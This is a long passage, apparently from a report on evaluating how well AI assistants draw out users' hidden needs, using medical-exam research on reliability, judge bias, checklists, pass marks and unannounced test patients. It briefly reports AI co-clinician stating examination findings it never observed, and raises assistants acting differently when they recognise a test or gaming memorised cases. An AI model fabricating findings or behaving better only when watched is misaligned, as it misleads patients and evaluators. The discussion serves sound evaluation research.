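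Published coefficients can be wrong too. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) reports a coefficient of 0.93 for an 18-station exam in Mexico. Its table gives a variance of 17.65 between students and 187.37 for the interaction between students and stations. With those values, the standard formula gives about 0.63.

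Researchers also dispute whether differences between cases are the main source of error. In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) analyzed exams of about 35 written cases each, taken by 6,342 Canadian medical graduates. About 80% of the error came from graduates doing well on one question and badly on another within the same case. The most reliable design had two or three questions per case. This suggests that an AI test could save effort by hiding two or three facts in each situation. The saving might be smaller, though, because separate written questions can test quite different knowledge, while uncovering each hidden fact in a conversation depends on the same few exchanges.

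### When more cases stop helping

Tests of AI assistants can have far more cases than a medical exam. VagueBench uses 250 requests and *MedConceal* has 300 patients. With the variances in the invented example, 250 cases would give a coefficient of 0.98, but the example leaves out any preference the judge has for particular assistants.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the effect of such preferences using 350,000 judgments of 42 AI systems. The systems were 14 language models, each given three different sets of instructions. Nine language-model judges scored the systems' answers from 0 to 5, three times each. The items came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand selected because the systems' answers varied widely in quality. None of the items was a conversation with a simulated user.

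With *i* items, *j* judges and *r* runs of each judgment, the error in a system's average score is:

> Error = V(system × item) / *i* + V(system × judge) / *j* + V(system × item × judge) / (*i* × *j*) + V(run) / (*i* × *j* × *r*)

The coefficient is V(system) / (V(system) + Error), as before. The system-by-judge variance measures how much judges differ in which systems they favor. A judge that scores one assistant higher for its polite style will keep doing so in every letter, so adding letters does not reduce this variance.

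The proof that items can't fix this takes one step. With a single judge, *j* is 1. As the number of items grows, every term divided by *i* shrinks toward zero, but the system-by-judge term has no *i* in it and stays the same size. The coefficient therefore approaches a ceiling:

> Ceiling with one judge = V(system) / ( V(system) + V(system × judge) )

The algebra is standard, and Anand's contribution was to measure the ceiling. Anand included three of the nine judges as experiments: a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. The main results use only the other six, which are current models a designer would be likely to choose.

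| Items | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 with 30 items: all nine | Judges needed for 0.80 with 30 items: six current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

Reliability has a ceiling whichever judges a designer accepts, but its height depends on which ones they are. With a single judge, reliability can't reach 0.80 on any of the four sets of items if the judge could be any of the nine, but it can on three of them if the judge is chosen from the six current models. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the researchers say which judges they consider acceptable.

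Better instructions can improve reliability more than adding judges does. When Anand replaced the general 0-to-5 scale with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the reliability ceiling on that benchmark rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material, and the number of judges needed for 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Under these instructions, reaching 0.75 took either two judges with 30 items or one judge with 77. One judge could not have reached 0.80 with any number of items.

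The ceiling rose almost to 1 when the judges compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. With one judge, the ceiling was 0.986. This estimate is rough because only 11 systems had complete data, but the bottom of its range (0.934) is above the ceilings for single scores in the table. Judges evidently agree much more about which of two answers is better than about how many points an answer deserves.

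Comparing two systems' answers introduces a different error, because the order of the answers affects which one wins. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always put the new system first could produce a typical improvement from the order alone. Running every comparison in both orders removes most of this bias, but a study still needs enough items. With 30 items and one judge, two systems' win rates had to differ by about 19 points before the difference was clearly more than noise.

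A judge could also compare two assistants' conversations about the same resignation letter. Comparison may help less here than it did for Anand's judges, who compared two answers to the same prompt, because the conversations may differ in length and in what the user disclosed.

Anand's high coefficients also depend on comparing very good systems with fairly poor ones. One judge put neighboring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, barely better than chance. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found the same pattern in customer-service conversations with simulated users. Across 25 assistant configurations, a judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with an automatic check of task success. But when two configurations had nearly equal success rates, the judge preferred the less successful one 31% of the time. Developers usually choose between similar versions, so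 a high coefficient across a wide range of assistants may not help them much.

A reliable score can still be wrong. On a set of news summaries that people had also rated, Anand raised the reliability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959 by adding items and language-model judges, but the judges' agreement with human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Replacing the models with people would not have solved the reliability problem, because the experts disagreed more than the models did about which summarizing systems were best.

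### The simulated user as a source of error

Anand's formula has no term for a simulated user because the study didn't use one. In a conversation test, an assistant may be unusually well suited to one user. For example, an assistant that asks several questions at once will do well with a user who answers all of them and badly with one who answers only the first.

The extension below is an inference from Anand's algebra and not a published result. For a test with *n* cases, *u* simulated users and *j* judges, it gives:

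> Error = V(assistant × case) / *n* + V(assistant × user) / *u* + V(assistant × judge) / *j* + remaining interactions and run-to-run noise

If this is right, there is also a limit to how reliable a test with a single simulated user can become by adding cases. Suppose the assistant-by-user variance in the invented example is 0.02, leaving out the judge and the remaining terms. With one simulated user, 24 cases give a coefficient of 0.61 instead of 0.80, and no number of cases could raise it above 0.71. If four simulated users share the 24 cases equally, the coefficient rises to 0.74. This takes no extra conversations, but each case must use the same simulated user for every assistant.

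To estimate the real assistant-by-user variance, researchers would have to run several assistants with several simulated users on the same cases, repeat each conversation, and keep the judges the same. Most published comparisons change the user but not the assistant. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on who played the user, but results for one assistant can't show whether the user's effect differs between assistants. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study.

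Two studies partly test whether the choice of simulated user changes the results. Bodhwani and colleagues ran all 25 of their configurations with two different simulated users. The judge's ranking matched the automatic check about equally well with either user, but this compares two ways of scoring the same conversations, so it doesn't show whether the two users produce similar rankings. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four assistants with three simulated users on the same 100 scenarios, and changing the user moved the results by at most 4 points. This suggests a small effect, but the design may have kept it small, because fixed rules decide what the simulated user does next and the language model only interprets the assistant's message and words the reply. Results could vary more if the language model also chose what to disclose.

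Even a good estimate would apply only to the kinds of user in the study. If four language models playing users were all too polite, their results would closely agree on which assistant is best, and the formula would count their shared error as a real difference between assistants.

### Repeating the same case

An assistant may ask about the permit in one run of the resignation case and not in the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures this kind of variation in 60,000 attempts at programming tasks. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some variation remained at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's word choice least random. An apparent improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

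Conversations can vary even more because the user's replies also change. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants with simulated callers and found that differences between runs accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance on measures scored by a judge. The researchers also had to rerun 12% of conversations, almost always because the simulated caller had departed from its instructions.

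Repeating a case averages out this noise but not case specificity. In the invented example, suppose that 0.20 of the 0.30 comes from stable differences in how well each assistant handles each case and 0.10 comes from noise between runs. With 24 conversations per assistant, a designer could run 8 cases three times each, for a coefficient of 0.63, or 24 cases once each, for 0.80. Even unlimited repeats of the 8 cases would give only 0.67. Anand likewise found that running each judgment once was the best use of every budget examined.

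When good cases are scarce, though, a designer who has used them all should repeat them, because writing and checking a new script may take days while rerunning an old one takes almost no work. Repeats are also necessary for questions about a single case, such as how often an assistant misses a suicidal patient. They can also help distinguish a stable weakness from a bad day, which clinical exams usually can't do easily because a student who takes the same case twice remembers it. An assistant with its memory switched off can take the same case fifty times. If it misses the permit every time but always finds the gambling debt, the difference between its results on the two cases is not due to chance.

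Repeated judgments show how consistent a judge is only if each one is made afresh. In Anand's study, the service that delivered the judges' scores had stored earlier responses and was returning them, so at first 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

### Leaked cases

Good cases are expensive, so examiners reuse them, and examinees may tell one another what is in them. Vu and Barrows reviewed several studies of exams that different groups of students took on different days. They found little obvious sharing of information, and what students did share had no significant or consistent effect on scores, whether or not the exam counted toward their progress.

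These findings may not carry over to AI assistants. A student might hear that one patient has thyroid disease, but a developer can train a model on the whole script, including the disclosure rules and the scoring key. This can happen by accident if the cases are on the internet. An assistant that has learned the resignation case might ask about the permit without noticing the cue.

Leaked cases can make a test look more reliable, and a generalizability coefficient doesn't detect them. If one assistant has seen all the cases and the others haven't, it will score consistently higher, and the formula will count that advantage as a real difference in ability.

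Comparing matched versions of a case shows whether an assistant has memorized an answer, but not whether it has memorized a question, because asking "What kind of permit is it?" works in every version. The designer needs unpublished cases with different hidden facts to detect memorized questions. An assistant has probably learned the published cases if it does much better on them than on new cases of similar difficulty, while other assistants do about equally well on both.

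## Checklists and global ratings

Someone scoring a conversation about the resignation letter could use a checklist of specific actions, each marked as done or not done, such as asking about the notice period or asking what kind of permit the user has. The scorer could instead give a global rating, which is one overall judgment of quality, or a few broad ones, on a scale such as 1 to 5. The two methods can rank the same assistants differently, and medical examiners have argued about them for more than thirty years.

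### The promise of objectivity

Examiners liked checklists because they seemed to remove opinion from scoring. Two people who disagree about whether a student is good with patients should still agree about whether the student asked about chest pain.

van der Vleuten, Norman and de Graaff (1991), in *Pitfalls in the pursuit of objectivity*, separated two ideas behind this appeal. Objectivity is a goal: scores free of subjective influence. "Objectification" is a set of strategies for reducing measurement error, and following the strategies doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. After reviewing studies that compared subjective and objectified methods, they concluded that the objectified ones were not inherently more reliable. They also warned that such methods could make the content of exams trivial and have a bad effect on how students study.

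Case specificity explains part of this result, because a checklist can't remove the luck of which cases come up. Writing a checklist also takes judgment. Doctors often disagree about which items to include and how to weight them, according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*.

### Evidence for global ratings

Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) compared the two formats in *Comparing the psychometric properties of checklists and global rating scales*. Fifty-three surgery residents performed operations on models at eight 15-minute stations. Two surgeons scored each station. One completed a checklist and then a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating.

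Checklist scores had a reliability of 0.79 across stations. Global ratings had a reliability of 0.89 when the surgeons had filled in a checklist first and 0.85 when they hadn't. Global ratings also tracked experience better. Checklist scores alone accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. The researchers concluded that global ratings by experts were better for exams of this kind.

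The residents in that study were operating on models, so it doesn't show how checklists and global ratings compare for conversations. *Validity and generalizability of global ratings in an objective structured clinical examination* comes closer, because it covers foreign medical graduates who saw standardized patients when applying to an Ontario training program in 1989 and 1990. Expert examiners rated each candidate's approach to the problem and attitude toward the patient on five-point scales, and the generalizability coefficients were satisfactory in both years.

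The strongest evidence against checklists comes from *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), which compared medical students, family practice residents and experienced family physicians at two psychiatry stations. The experienced physicians got significantly higher global ratings than the other groups, but significantly lower checklist scores.

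For years, many examiners treated this as a general rule. Wood and Pugh (2019) tested it in *Are rating scales really better than checklists for measuring increasing levels of expertise?*, using 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. At 13 stations, both rose equally. These results make the psychiatry result look unusual but don't fully contradict it, because all of Wood and Pugh's examinees were still in training, while the doctors who lost marks in the psychiatry study had finished theirs.

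### How reliable each format is

Later studies have found different levels of agreement among raters using checklists. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014), eight raters scored videos of 22 Dutch residents treating a simulated emergency. The raters agreed poorly on checklist items such as whether the resident had given oxygen. They came from different specialties and told the researchers they disagreed about which items were relevant. The residents had also averaged 93% on the checklist when examiners first scored them, which left little variation for raters to agree about.

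In *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015), twelve raters watched twelve students do four tasks, including putting a halter on a cow. Six of the raters had experience scoring such exams and six had none. In *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023), physicians used both checklists and domain-based ratings to score 71 Saudi medical students at three stations with simulated patients.

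Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, combined results from 45 studies. The table puts their averages beside the individual studies:

| Study | What the figure measures | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regehr and colleagues | Consistency across stations | 0.79 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Dankbaar and colleagues | Agreement between raters | 0.30 to 0.39 | 0.50 |
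| Read and colleagues, experienced raters | Consistency across stations and raters | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Read and colleagues, novice raters | Consistency across stations and raters | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Mahmoud, three groups of students | Consistency across stations | 0.43 to 0.80 | 0.46 to 0.77 |
| Ilgen and colleagues | Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Ilgen and colleagues | Consistency across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

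On average, raters agree about equally well with either format, and global ratings are more consistent across stations. Nearly half the studies in the review covered surgery, and most of the rest covered endoscopy, resuscitation or anesthesia, so the averages mainly reflect ratings of procedures. Conversation may be harder to rate, since Dankbaar and colleagues' raters agreed least (0.27) on a set of broad ratings of communication.

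Higher consistency across stations is not necessarily an advantage. A global rating may be consistent because it measures a general skill, or because raters respond to something else that is the same at every station, such as a confident manner. In the review, items on a global scale also agreed more closely with one another (0.92) than checklist items did (0.66), which would happen if one general impression influenced them all. Judges could also rate an AI assistant consistently because they reward its style.

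### Why experience can cost marks

An inexperienced doctor collects a lot of information and hopes a diagnosis will emerge, while an expert has a good idea of what might be wrong and asks only the few questions that would settle it. On a twenty-item checklist, the expert loses marks for skipping questions that weren't worth asking.

Examinees also adapt to the scoring. Mahmoud describes a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions, while those who expected global ratings asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient. Each group did better on the format it expected. Developers who train an assistant on checklist scores should expect a similar effect, because training reinforces whatever earns marks.

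*How to measure the quality of the OSCE* (Pell, Fuller and colleagues, 2010) describes a flawed station that tested what a student would do about a needlestick injury, with an emphasis on safe decisions. Weaker students earned many marks for going through the process without making the decisions the station was meant to test. Some got a good checklist score but a failing overall grade from the same examiner. The examiners planned to rewrite the station and its checklist before using it again.

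The main American licensing exam dropped its checklist for history-taking because the checklist was poor at separating stronger candidates from weaker ones, according to *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs* (Pell, Homer and Fuller, 2015). History-taking is the part of a clinical exam most like drawing out a hidden intent.

### The case for checklists

A student who missed the checklist item on suicidal thoughts knows what to change, but a student who got 2 out of 5 for "communication" doesn't. Ilgen and colleagues note that checklists help raters give feedback and are fairly easy to use for raters who don't know the clinical task well. Mahmoud points out that global grades are also harder to defend if a candidate appeals. A developer needs the same detail to find out why an assistant's score fell.

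The claim that checklists reduce the need for experts has weak support. In a study by Read and colleagues, novices were much less reliable with the checklist than with the global rating. But the novices had no training in either, and they always completed the checklist first, so they knew each performance better when they gave the global rating.

Many criticisms of checklists apply only to lists that give every item one mark. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a more flexible kind that the University of Leeds uses. Examiners group small actions into larger items, allow partial credit, and give more marks for the "key features" of a case. For example, a student can earn up to 4 marks for exploring the strain on a patient's carer, but only 2 for washing their hands.

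Homer and colleagues rescored a final-year exam as if every item were worth one mark. This changed the result for eight students, or 3% of the class. If the students close to the pass mark make up a tenth of the class, as the researchers assume, the change affected about 30% of them. Overall reliability barely changed (0.69 with the weights and 0.68 without). The simpler scoring also removed partial credit, so the study can't show how much of the change came from the weights alone.

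The two formats match more closely at some stations than at others. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, compared them at 20 stations taken by 93 students. The checklist score accounted for between 35% and 87% of the variation in the global rating. The lowest figure came from a physical examination station where students averaged 98%, which left little variation to correlate. The five history-taking stations ranged from 40% to 85%, so a designer can't assume that one format can replace the other.

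### Doctors and AI systems on a video call

Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, used both formats to test AI co-clinician, a Google system that consults with patients by video. One part of the system talks to the patient while a planning part tracks what information is still needed. They compared the full system with a version without the planning part, with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and with three primary care physicians.

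Ten resident physicians played the patients in 20 scenarios. The scripts listed the facts that a patient should give only when asked, and linked them to the decisions they affected. The residents took part in 120 consultations, 30 for each of the four arms. Immediately after each one, the resident who had played the patient scored it on two forms. The case-specific form had narrow items worth 0, 1 or 2 points. For a patient whose "back pain" is really a shoulder injury, one item was whether the doctor distinguished spinal pain from shoulder pain. The general form was the same for every case and had questions such as "How empathic was the doctor?", rated from 1 to 5.

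Two different residents played the patient in 10 of the scenarios, so the researchers could check whether they ranked the physicians, AI co-clinician and GPT-Realtime in the same order. The measure is Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite ones. These are some of the results:

| What the residents scored | Form | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
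| Total score | Case-specific | 0.92 |
| History-taking | Case-specific | 0.88 |
| Asking about danger signs | Case-specific | 0.71 |
| Deciding how urgently the patient needs care | Case-specific | 0.55 |
| Eliciting the family history | General | 0.86 |
| List of possible diagnoses | General | 0.71 |
| Empathy | General | 0.44 |
| Explaining clearly | General | 0.14 |
| Seeking and addressing the patient's concerns | General | −0.06 |

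Shah and colleagues conclude that narrow items were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings. The rating closest to finding a hidden intent showed no agreement. A designer would therefore have little reason to trust a 1-to-5 rating, from a single conversation, of how well an assistant "sought the user's concerns."

However, the format may not be the main reason. The residents agreed very well on one broad rating, eliciting the family history, presumably because a doctor either asks about the family or doesn't. They disagreed most about qualities that are hard to observe. Total scores also have an advantage because adding up many items averages out some of the noise. And the two residents scored different conversations, so the figures mix differences of opinion with differences in what happened.

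The gap between AI co-clinician and the physicians also differed between the two forms. On the general form, AI co-clinician's management plan was rated 82%, compared with 90% for the physicians. On the case-specific items for danger signs, it scored 67% and the physicians scored 87%. In a depression case, it did not properly ask about self-harm. GPT-Realtime scored 20% on danger signs.

Shah and colleagues argue that examiners validated global ratings on people, and that AI systems fail differently. The physicians spoke more fluently when they were more confident about the condition, so raters could learn something from their fluency. AI co-clinician stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions. Similarly, in *MedConceal*, Doctor-R1 was warm toward patients but failed to probe. If Shah and colleagues are right, the research favoring global ratings for doctors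 may not apply to assistants.

But the biggest weakness in AI co-clinician's history-taking also appeared on the general form, where it scored 39% for eliciting past medical history and the physicians scored 93%. The gap was much smaller on the case-specific history-taking items, 80% to 93%. A checklist can only detect failures that its author anticipated. These items covered only what the case writers considered important, while the broad question on the general form covered everything.

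The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, which could have affected the scores on either form. One person also filled in both forms, and Shah and colleagues recommend using several reviewers per consultation in future.

### What to ask a judge for

Physicians did the scoring in that study, and a language-model judge may behave differently. A model can check a hundred items without fatigue, which removes a practical objection to long checklists. But it can apply a badly written item too literally, giving credit for "asks about the permit" when the assistant only asked whether to mention the permit in the letter.

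The AI tests already use both formats. AskBench has a checklist of missing facts, while the psychiatric study combined ratings from 1 to 5 with a list of specific failures. Designers can also have judges compare two answers. Anand's judges agreed more when they did this than when they scored each answer separately.

Shah and colleagues found that AI co-clinician sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently because they fitted the diagnosis. An assistant could therefore earn credit on an item such as "identifies the tender area" for a finding it made up. The researchers suggest that scorers link each conclusion to the evidence for it. In the resignation case, the judge would have to quote the user's line about the residence permit before giving the assistant credit for uncovering it.

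A designer could test whether a checklist or a global rating works better for a particular judge by writing pairs of conversations in which one assistant is polished but misses the hidden fact and the other is blunt but finds it. Several judges would score every pair in both formats. The better format is the one in which the blunt assistant scores higher more often, provided that assistants that are blunt and wrong don't also score well.

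### Two resignation conversations

Here is one such pair, invented for the version of the case where the user's residence permit depends on the job. The user's opening message is the same as before.

One assistant asks twelve routine questions, two at a time. It asks who the letter is for, the user's last day, the notice period in the contract, why the user is leaving, what tone to use, and whether to offer help with a handover. It also asks for the user's job title, start date and address, whether to thank anyone, whether the letter will go by email, and how long it should be. The user follows the script and never mentions the residence permit. The assistant writes an excellent letter, and the user says they will send it today.

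The other assistant asks whether the paperwork is for a residence permit that depends on the job. The user says the company sponsors it. The assistant asks whether the user knows how resigning would affect the permit, and the user hasn't thought about it. The assistant then drafts a letter with blanks for the names and dates, and tells the user to check their right to stay before sending it. The user agrees.

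The designer's checklist has ten items. In the weighted version, the warning is the key item:

| Item | Plain marks | Weighted marks | Twelve routine questions | Follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks who the letter is for | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Asks for the last day | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Asks about notice in the contract | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Asks the reason for leaving | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
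| Asks about tone | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Asks about a handover | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Writes a clear letter giving a month's notice | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks what the permit is | 1 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Asks what resigning would do to it | 1 | 2 | No | Yes |
| Warns the user to check before sending | 1 | 8 | No | Yes |
| **Plain score** | 10 | – | 7 (70%) | 4 (40%) |
| **Weighted score** | – | 22 | 8 (36%) | 16 (73%) |

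The plain checklist ranks the wrong assistant first by a wide margin. The weighted checklist corrects this, but only because its weights differ so much. If the three permit items were worth 4 marks each and all the others 2, as in the Leeds examples, the assistants would tie at 14. Each extra routine item reduces the influence of the important ones, so the designer should also delete items that don't matter.

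A global rating depends on whether the scorer has read the script. A scorer who has read it might give the assistant that asked twelve questions 1 out of 5 for missing the permit, and give the other assistant 4 rather than 5 because it left blanks it could have filled. A scorer who sees only the conversations might give both 4.

The weighted checklist still has a loophole. An assistant that asks no questions and adds a permit warning to every resignation letter would score 10 out of 22, more than the assistant that asked twelve questions. An assistant should get the 8 marks for the warning only if the user has already disclosed the permit, and it should lose marks for giving the warning in the parking-permit version.

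### Setting a pass mark

Neither 73% nor a rating of 4 shows whether an assistant is good enough. Medical schools often use both scores to decide, through a method called borderline regression. At each station, the examiner fills in a checklist and also gives a global grade. In Pell and colleagues' exams, the grades are 0 (clear fail), 1 (borderline), 2 (clear pass), 3 (very good pass) and 4 (excellent pass). A statistician then fits a straight line that predicts checklist scores from grades:

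> Checklist score = intercept + slope × grade

The pass mark is the checklist score that the line predicts for a grade of 1. Experts' overall judgments therefore determine how many checklist marks an examinee needs to pass, and a hard station automatically gets a lower pass mark.

Suppose a designer scores six assistants on one case, with a plain checklist of 20 items:

| Assistant | Global grade | Checklist score |
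|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 14 |
| D | 3 | 15 |
| E | 4 | 20 |
| F | 0 | 15 |

For the first five assistants, the line is 5.6 + 3.5 × grade, so the pass mark is 9.1. Assistant F asked many routine questions and missed the hidden fact. Including F changes the line to about 9.1 + 2.3 × grade and raises the pass mark to about 11.5. F still passes comfortably with a score of 15, although the examiner gave it a clear fail.

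The line's fit gives some warning of the problem. The grades account for 96% of the variation in checklist scores without F, but only 55% with F. But Pell and colleagues treat anything above 50% as a reasonable relationship, so this case would probably not have been flagged for review. Their 2015 paper shows the same weakness in real exams. At one station with 230 students, 26 passed the checklist but received only a borderline grade, while 9 failed the checklist although the examiner gave them a clear pass. Across four years of exams, 15% to 20% of stations had a substantial mismatch of some kind.

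One outlier matters much more in a small group. In a Leeds exam with 241 students, removing the outliers changed the overall pass mark by less than 0.2%, whereas assistant F moved the pass mark by more than two items out of 20. Cade and Mueller, in *Measuring the quality of an objective structured clinical examination*, adapt the usual quality checks to smaller groups, but even their example has 24 examinees. A designer with six assistants could run each one many times and fit the line to all the conversations. That would make the line more stable, although fifty runs of one assistant are less informative than runs of fifty different assistants.

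The designer also has to define "borderline." Medical examiners share an idea of a newly qualified doctor who is only just safe to practice. People who grade assistants need an equivalent description, which should depend on how the assistant will be used. An assistant that sometimes misses the permit might be acceptable for drafting letters that a lawyer will check, but not for advising people who will send their letters the same day.

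Exams usually add up the pass marks from all the stations, so a candidate can make up for a bad station with good ones. Some medical schools limit this by requiring candidates to pass a minimum number of stations as well. A test of assistants may need a stricter rule for its most serious cases, because an assistant that misses a suicidal patient shouldn't be able to pass by doing well on less serious cases, such as writing a resignation letter.

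## Tests the examinee does and does not recognise

A candidate in the British licensing exam knows that the patient is acting and that the examiners have hidden something, so the candidate has a reason to look for it that the same doctor would lack in an ordinary clinic. The exam therefore measures what doctors can do, which may be more than they usually do. To measure everyday practice, researchers send unannounced standardized patients, as Weiner and colleagues did with their 111 internists. An AI assistant may likewise handle the resignation letter differently if it works out that the user isn't really resigning.

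### Getting an actor into a clinic

An unannounced patient needs a false identity. In *Unannounced standardized patients*, Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014) describe 60 visits to a New York clinic. The actors had clinic cards, invented insurance details and a recorder hidden in a purse or pocket, and they filled in their checklists afterward to avoid detection. They observed habits that staff would probably have corrected for an inspector. Medical assistants asked the patient's name in only 3 of the 60 visits, and no actor saw them wash their hands.

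Some studies also need an accomplice. In a New Jersey experiment, *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, a staff member at each practice made sure the actors got appointments without insurance, and later blanked out their records so the visits wouldn't affect billing or quality scores.

Researchers usually ask for consent in advance but keep the date vague. The New York clinic told its staff that actors would come sometime in the coming year. For *Medication Recommendation, Counseling, and Pricing for Nasal Sprays in German Community Pharmacies*, the researchers sent pharmacies a letter saying only that visits would take place in 2020, and the pharmacies could not opt out. Such a warning may make people slightly more careful with everyone, so even an unannounced visit can make everyday practice look a little better than it is.

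### Who notices

Published detection rates run from zero to more than 20%, partly because researchers count differently. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found a rate of about 3% in the three reports that gave one. Song and colleagues reported a rate of zero because none of the Chinese doctors who consulted by text message voiced suspicion, though a doctor with doubts might have kept quiet. In New York, 22% of the resident doctors reported detecting an actor. Most realized only after the visit, often by talking to colleagues, so it can't have changed what they did during the visit.

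The New Jersey researchers emailed each provider after the visit, explained that one of their patients had been an actor, and asked whether they had suspected this at the time. Providers said they had suspected an actor in 19 visits and had thought the patient was real in 73. They didn't reply about the other 125. The detection rate is therefore 9% of all visits or 21% of those with an answer, and some of the reported suspicion may be hindsight.

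Researchers also disagree about what to do with detected visits. In two pharmacy studies, pharmacists reported their suspicions by telephone (*Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*) or on a form (*Using the Simulated Patient Methodology to Assess Paracetamol-Related Counselling for Headache*), and the researchers planned to discard any visit a pharmacist had identified. The New York and New Jersey researchers kept detected visits and checked whether performance was better in them. Neither team found a difference, although 19 suspected visits were enough to reveal only a large one.

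For a test of elicitation, it seems safer to keep visits in which the examinee detected the actor. An examinee who asks a lot of questions has more chances to notice an odd answer, so discarding detected visits could remove some of the best questioners.

### What providers knew and what they did

The difference between what clinicians can do and what they do in practice is known as the know-do gap. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) measured this gap in rural Sichuan, in western China. They first tested the knowledge of 306 providers at village clinics and township health centers. In this test, which they call a clinical vignette, one member of the survey team played the patient from a script while another took notes, and the provider had to ask for the facts rather than read them in a written case.

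A month later, actors with the same scripts visited a sample of the clinics unannounced. The providers had agreed to a visit "at some point in the next 6 months". The diabetes patient began, "Doctor, I've been very thirsty recently," and the angina patient complained of chest pains. Providers had to question the patient both times, so the comparison is better evidence of the effect of knowing it's a test than a comparison with an exam paper would be.

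| | Diabetes, announced | Diabetes, unannounced | Angina, announced | Angina, unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential questions and exams covered | 41.7% | 27.1% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Correct diagnosis | 94.6% | 80.0% | 16.9% | 20.5% |
| Correct treatment | 34.4% | 34.1% | 73.4% | 60.2% |
| Correct drug, if the provider gave any | 94.8% | 52.4% | 37.0% | 15.1% |

With the unannounced patients, providers covered about a third fewer of the essential items for diabetes and a sixth fewer for angina. They also prescribed correct drugs less often, and all these drops were statistically significant. But providers were no worse at diagnosing angina when they didn't know it was a test, because few could diagnose it even when they did know. The share who specified type 2 diabetes fell from 30.1% to 4.4%, but this may exaggerate the problem, since a provider might think "diabetes" is enough to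 tell a patient.

The providers had already encountered the script before they saw the actors, which should have helped them, so the order of the tests probably made the gap look smaller. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain the gap well either, since the providers in the survey saw an average of only 43 patients a week.

Another Chinese study, *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), reversed the order by sending actors to 104 village providers in Yunnan before giving an announced version of the same case to all 370 in the study. Providers who knew they were being tested prescribed more drugs but were no more likely to choose the correct ones. Among those who prescribed anything, 10% chose the correct medicines in the announced case and 12% did with the actors. However, 55% prescribed five or more drugs in the announced case, and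 none did with the actors. Part of this difference arose because the actors had to refuse injections.

### Feedback after unannounced visits

The New Jersey experiment used unannounced patients to try to improve care. Fifty-nine providers at 22 practices agreed to see four actors each. After two visits, each provider received a report comparing their performance with everyone else's and had a coaching call with a physician. Two more actors then visited. The order of the cases was random, and the actors made 217 visits in all.

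Providers did 46% of what the checklists called for before the feedback and 56% after it. The improvement was uneven:

| What the provider should have done | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Give evidence-based guidance on quitting smoking | 24% | 58% |
| Identify depression | 52% | 70% |
| Manage back pain without opioids | 74% | 84% |
| Identify why the patient wasn't taking diabetes medication | 59% | 60% |
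| Identify the patient's resistance to cancer screening | 39% | 34% |

The last two items are the closest to finding a hidden intent, and neither improved. One possible explanation is that a provider can learn to screen every patient for depression, but finding out why a particular patient skips pills requires following up on what that patient says. However, the estimates are imprecise enough to hide a sizable improvement. The experiment also had no comparison group of providers who saw actors without getting feedback, so some of the overall gain may have come from knowing that more actors would visit.

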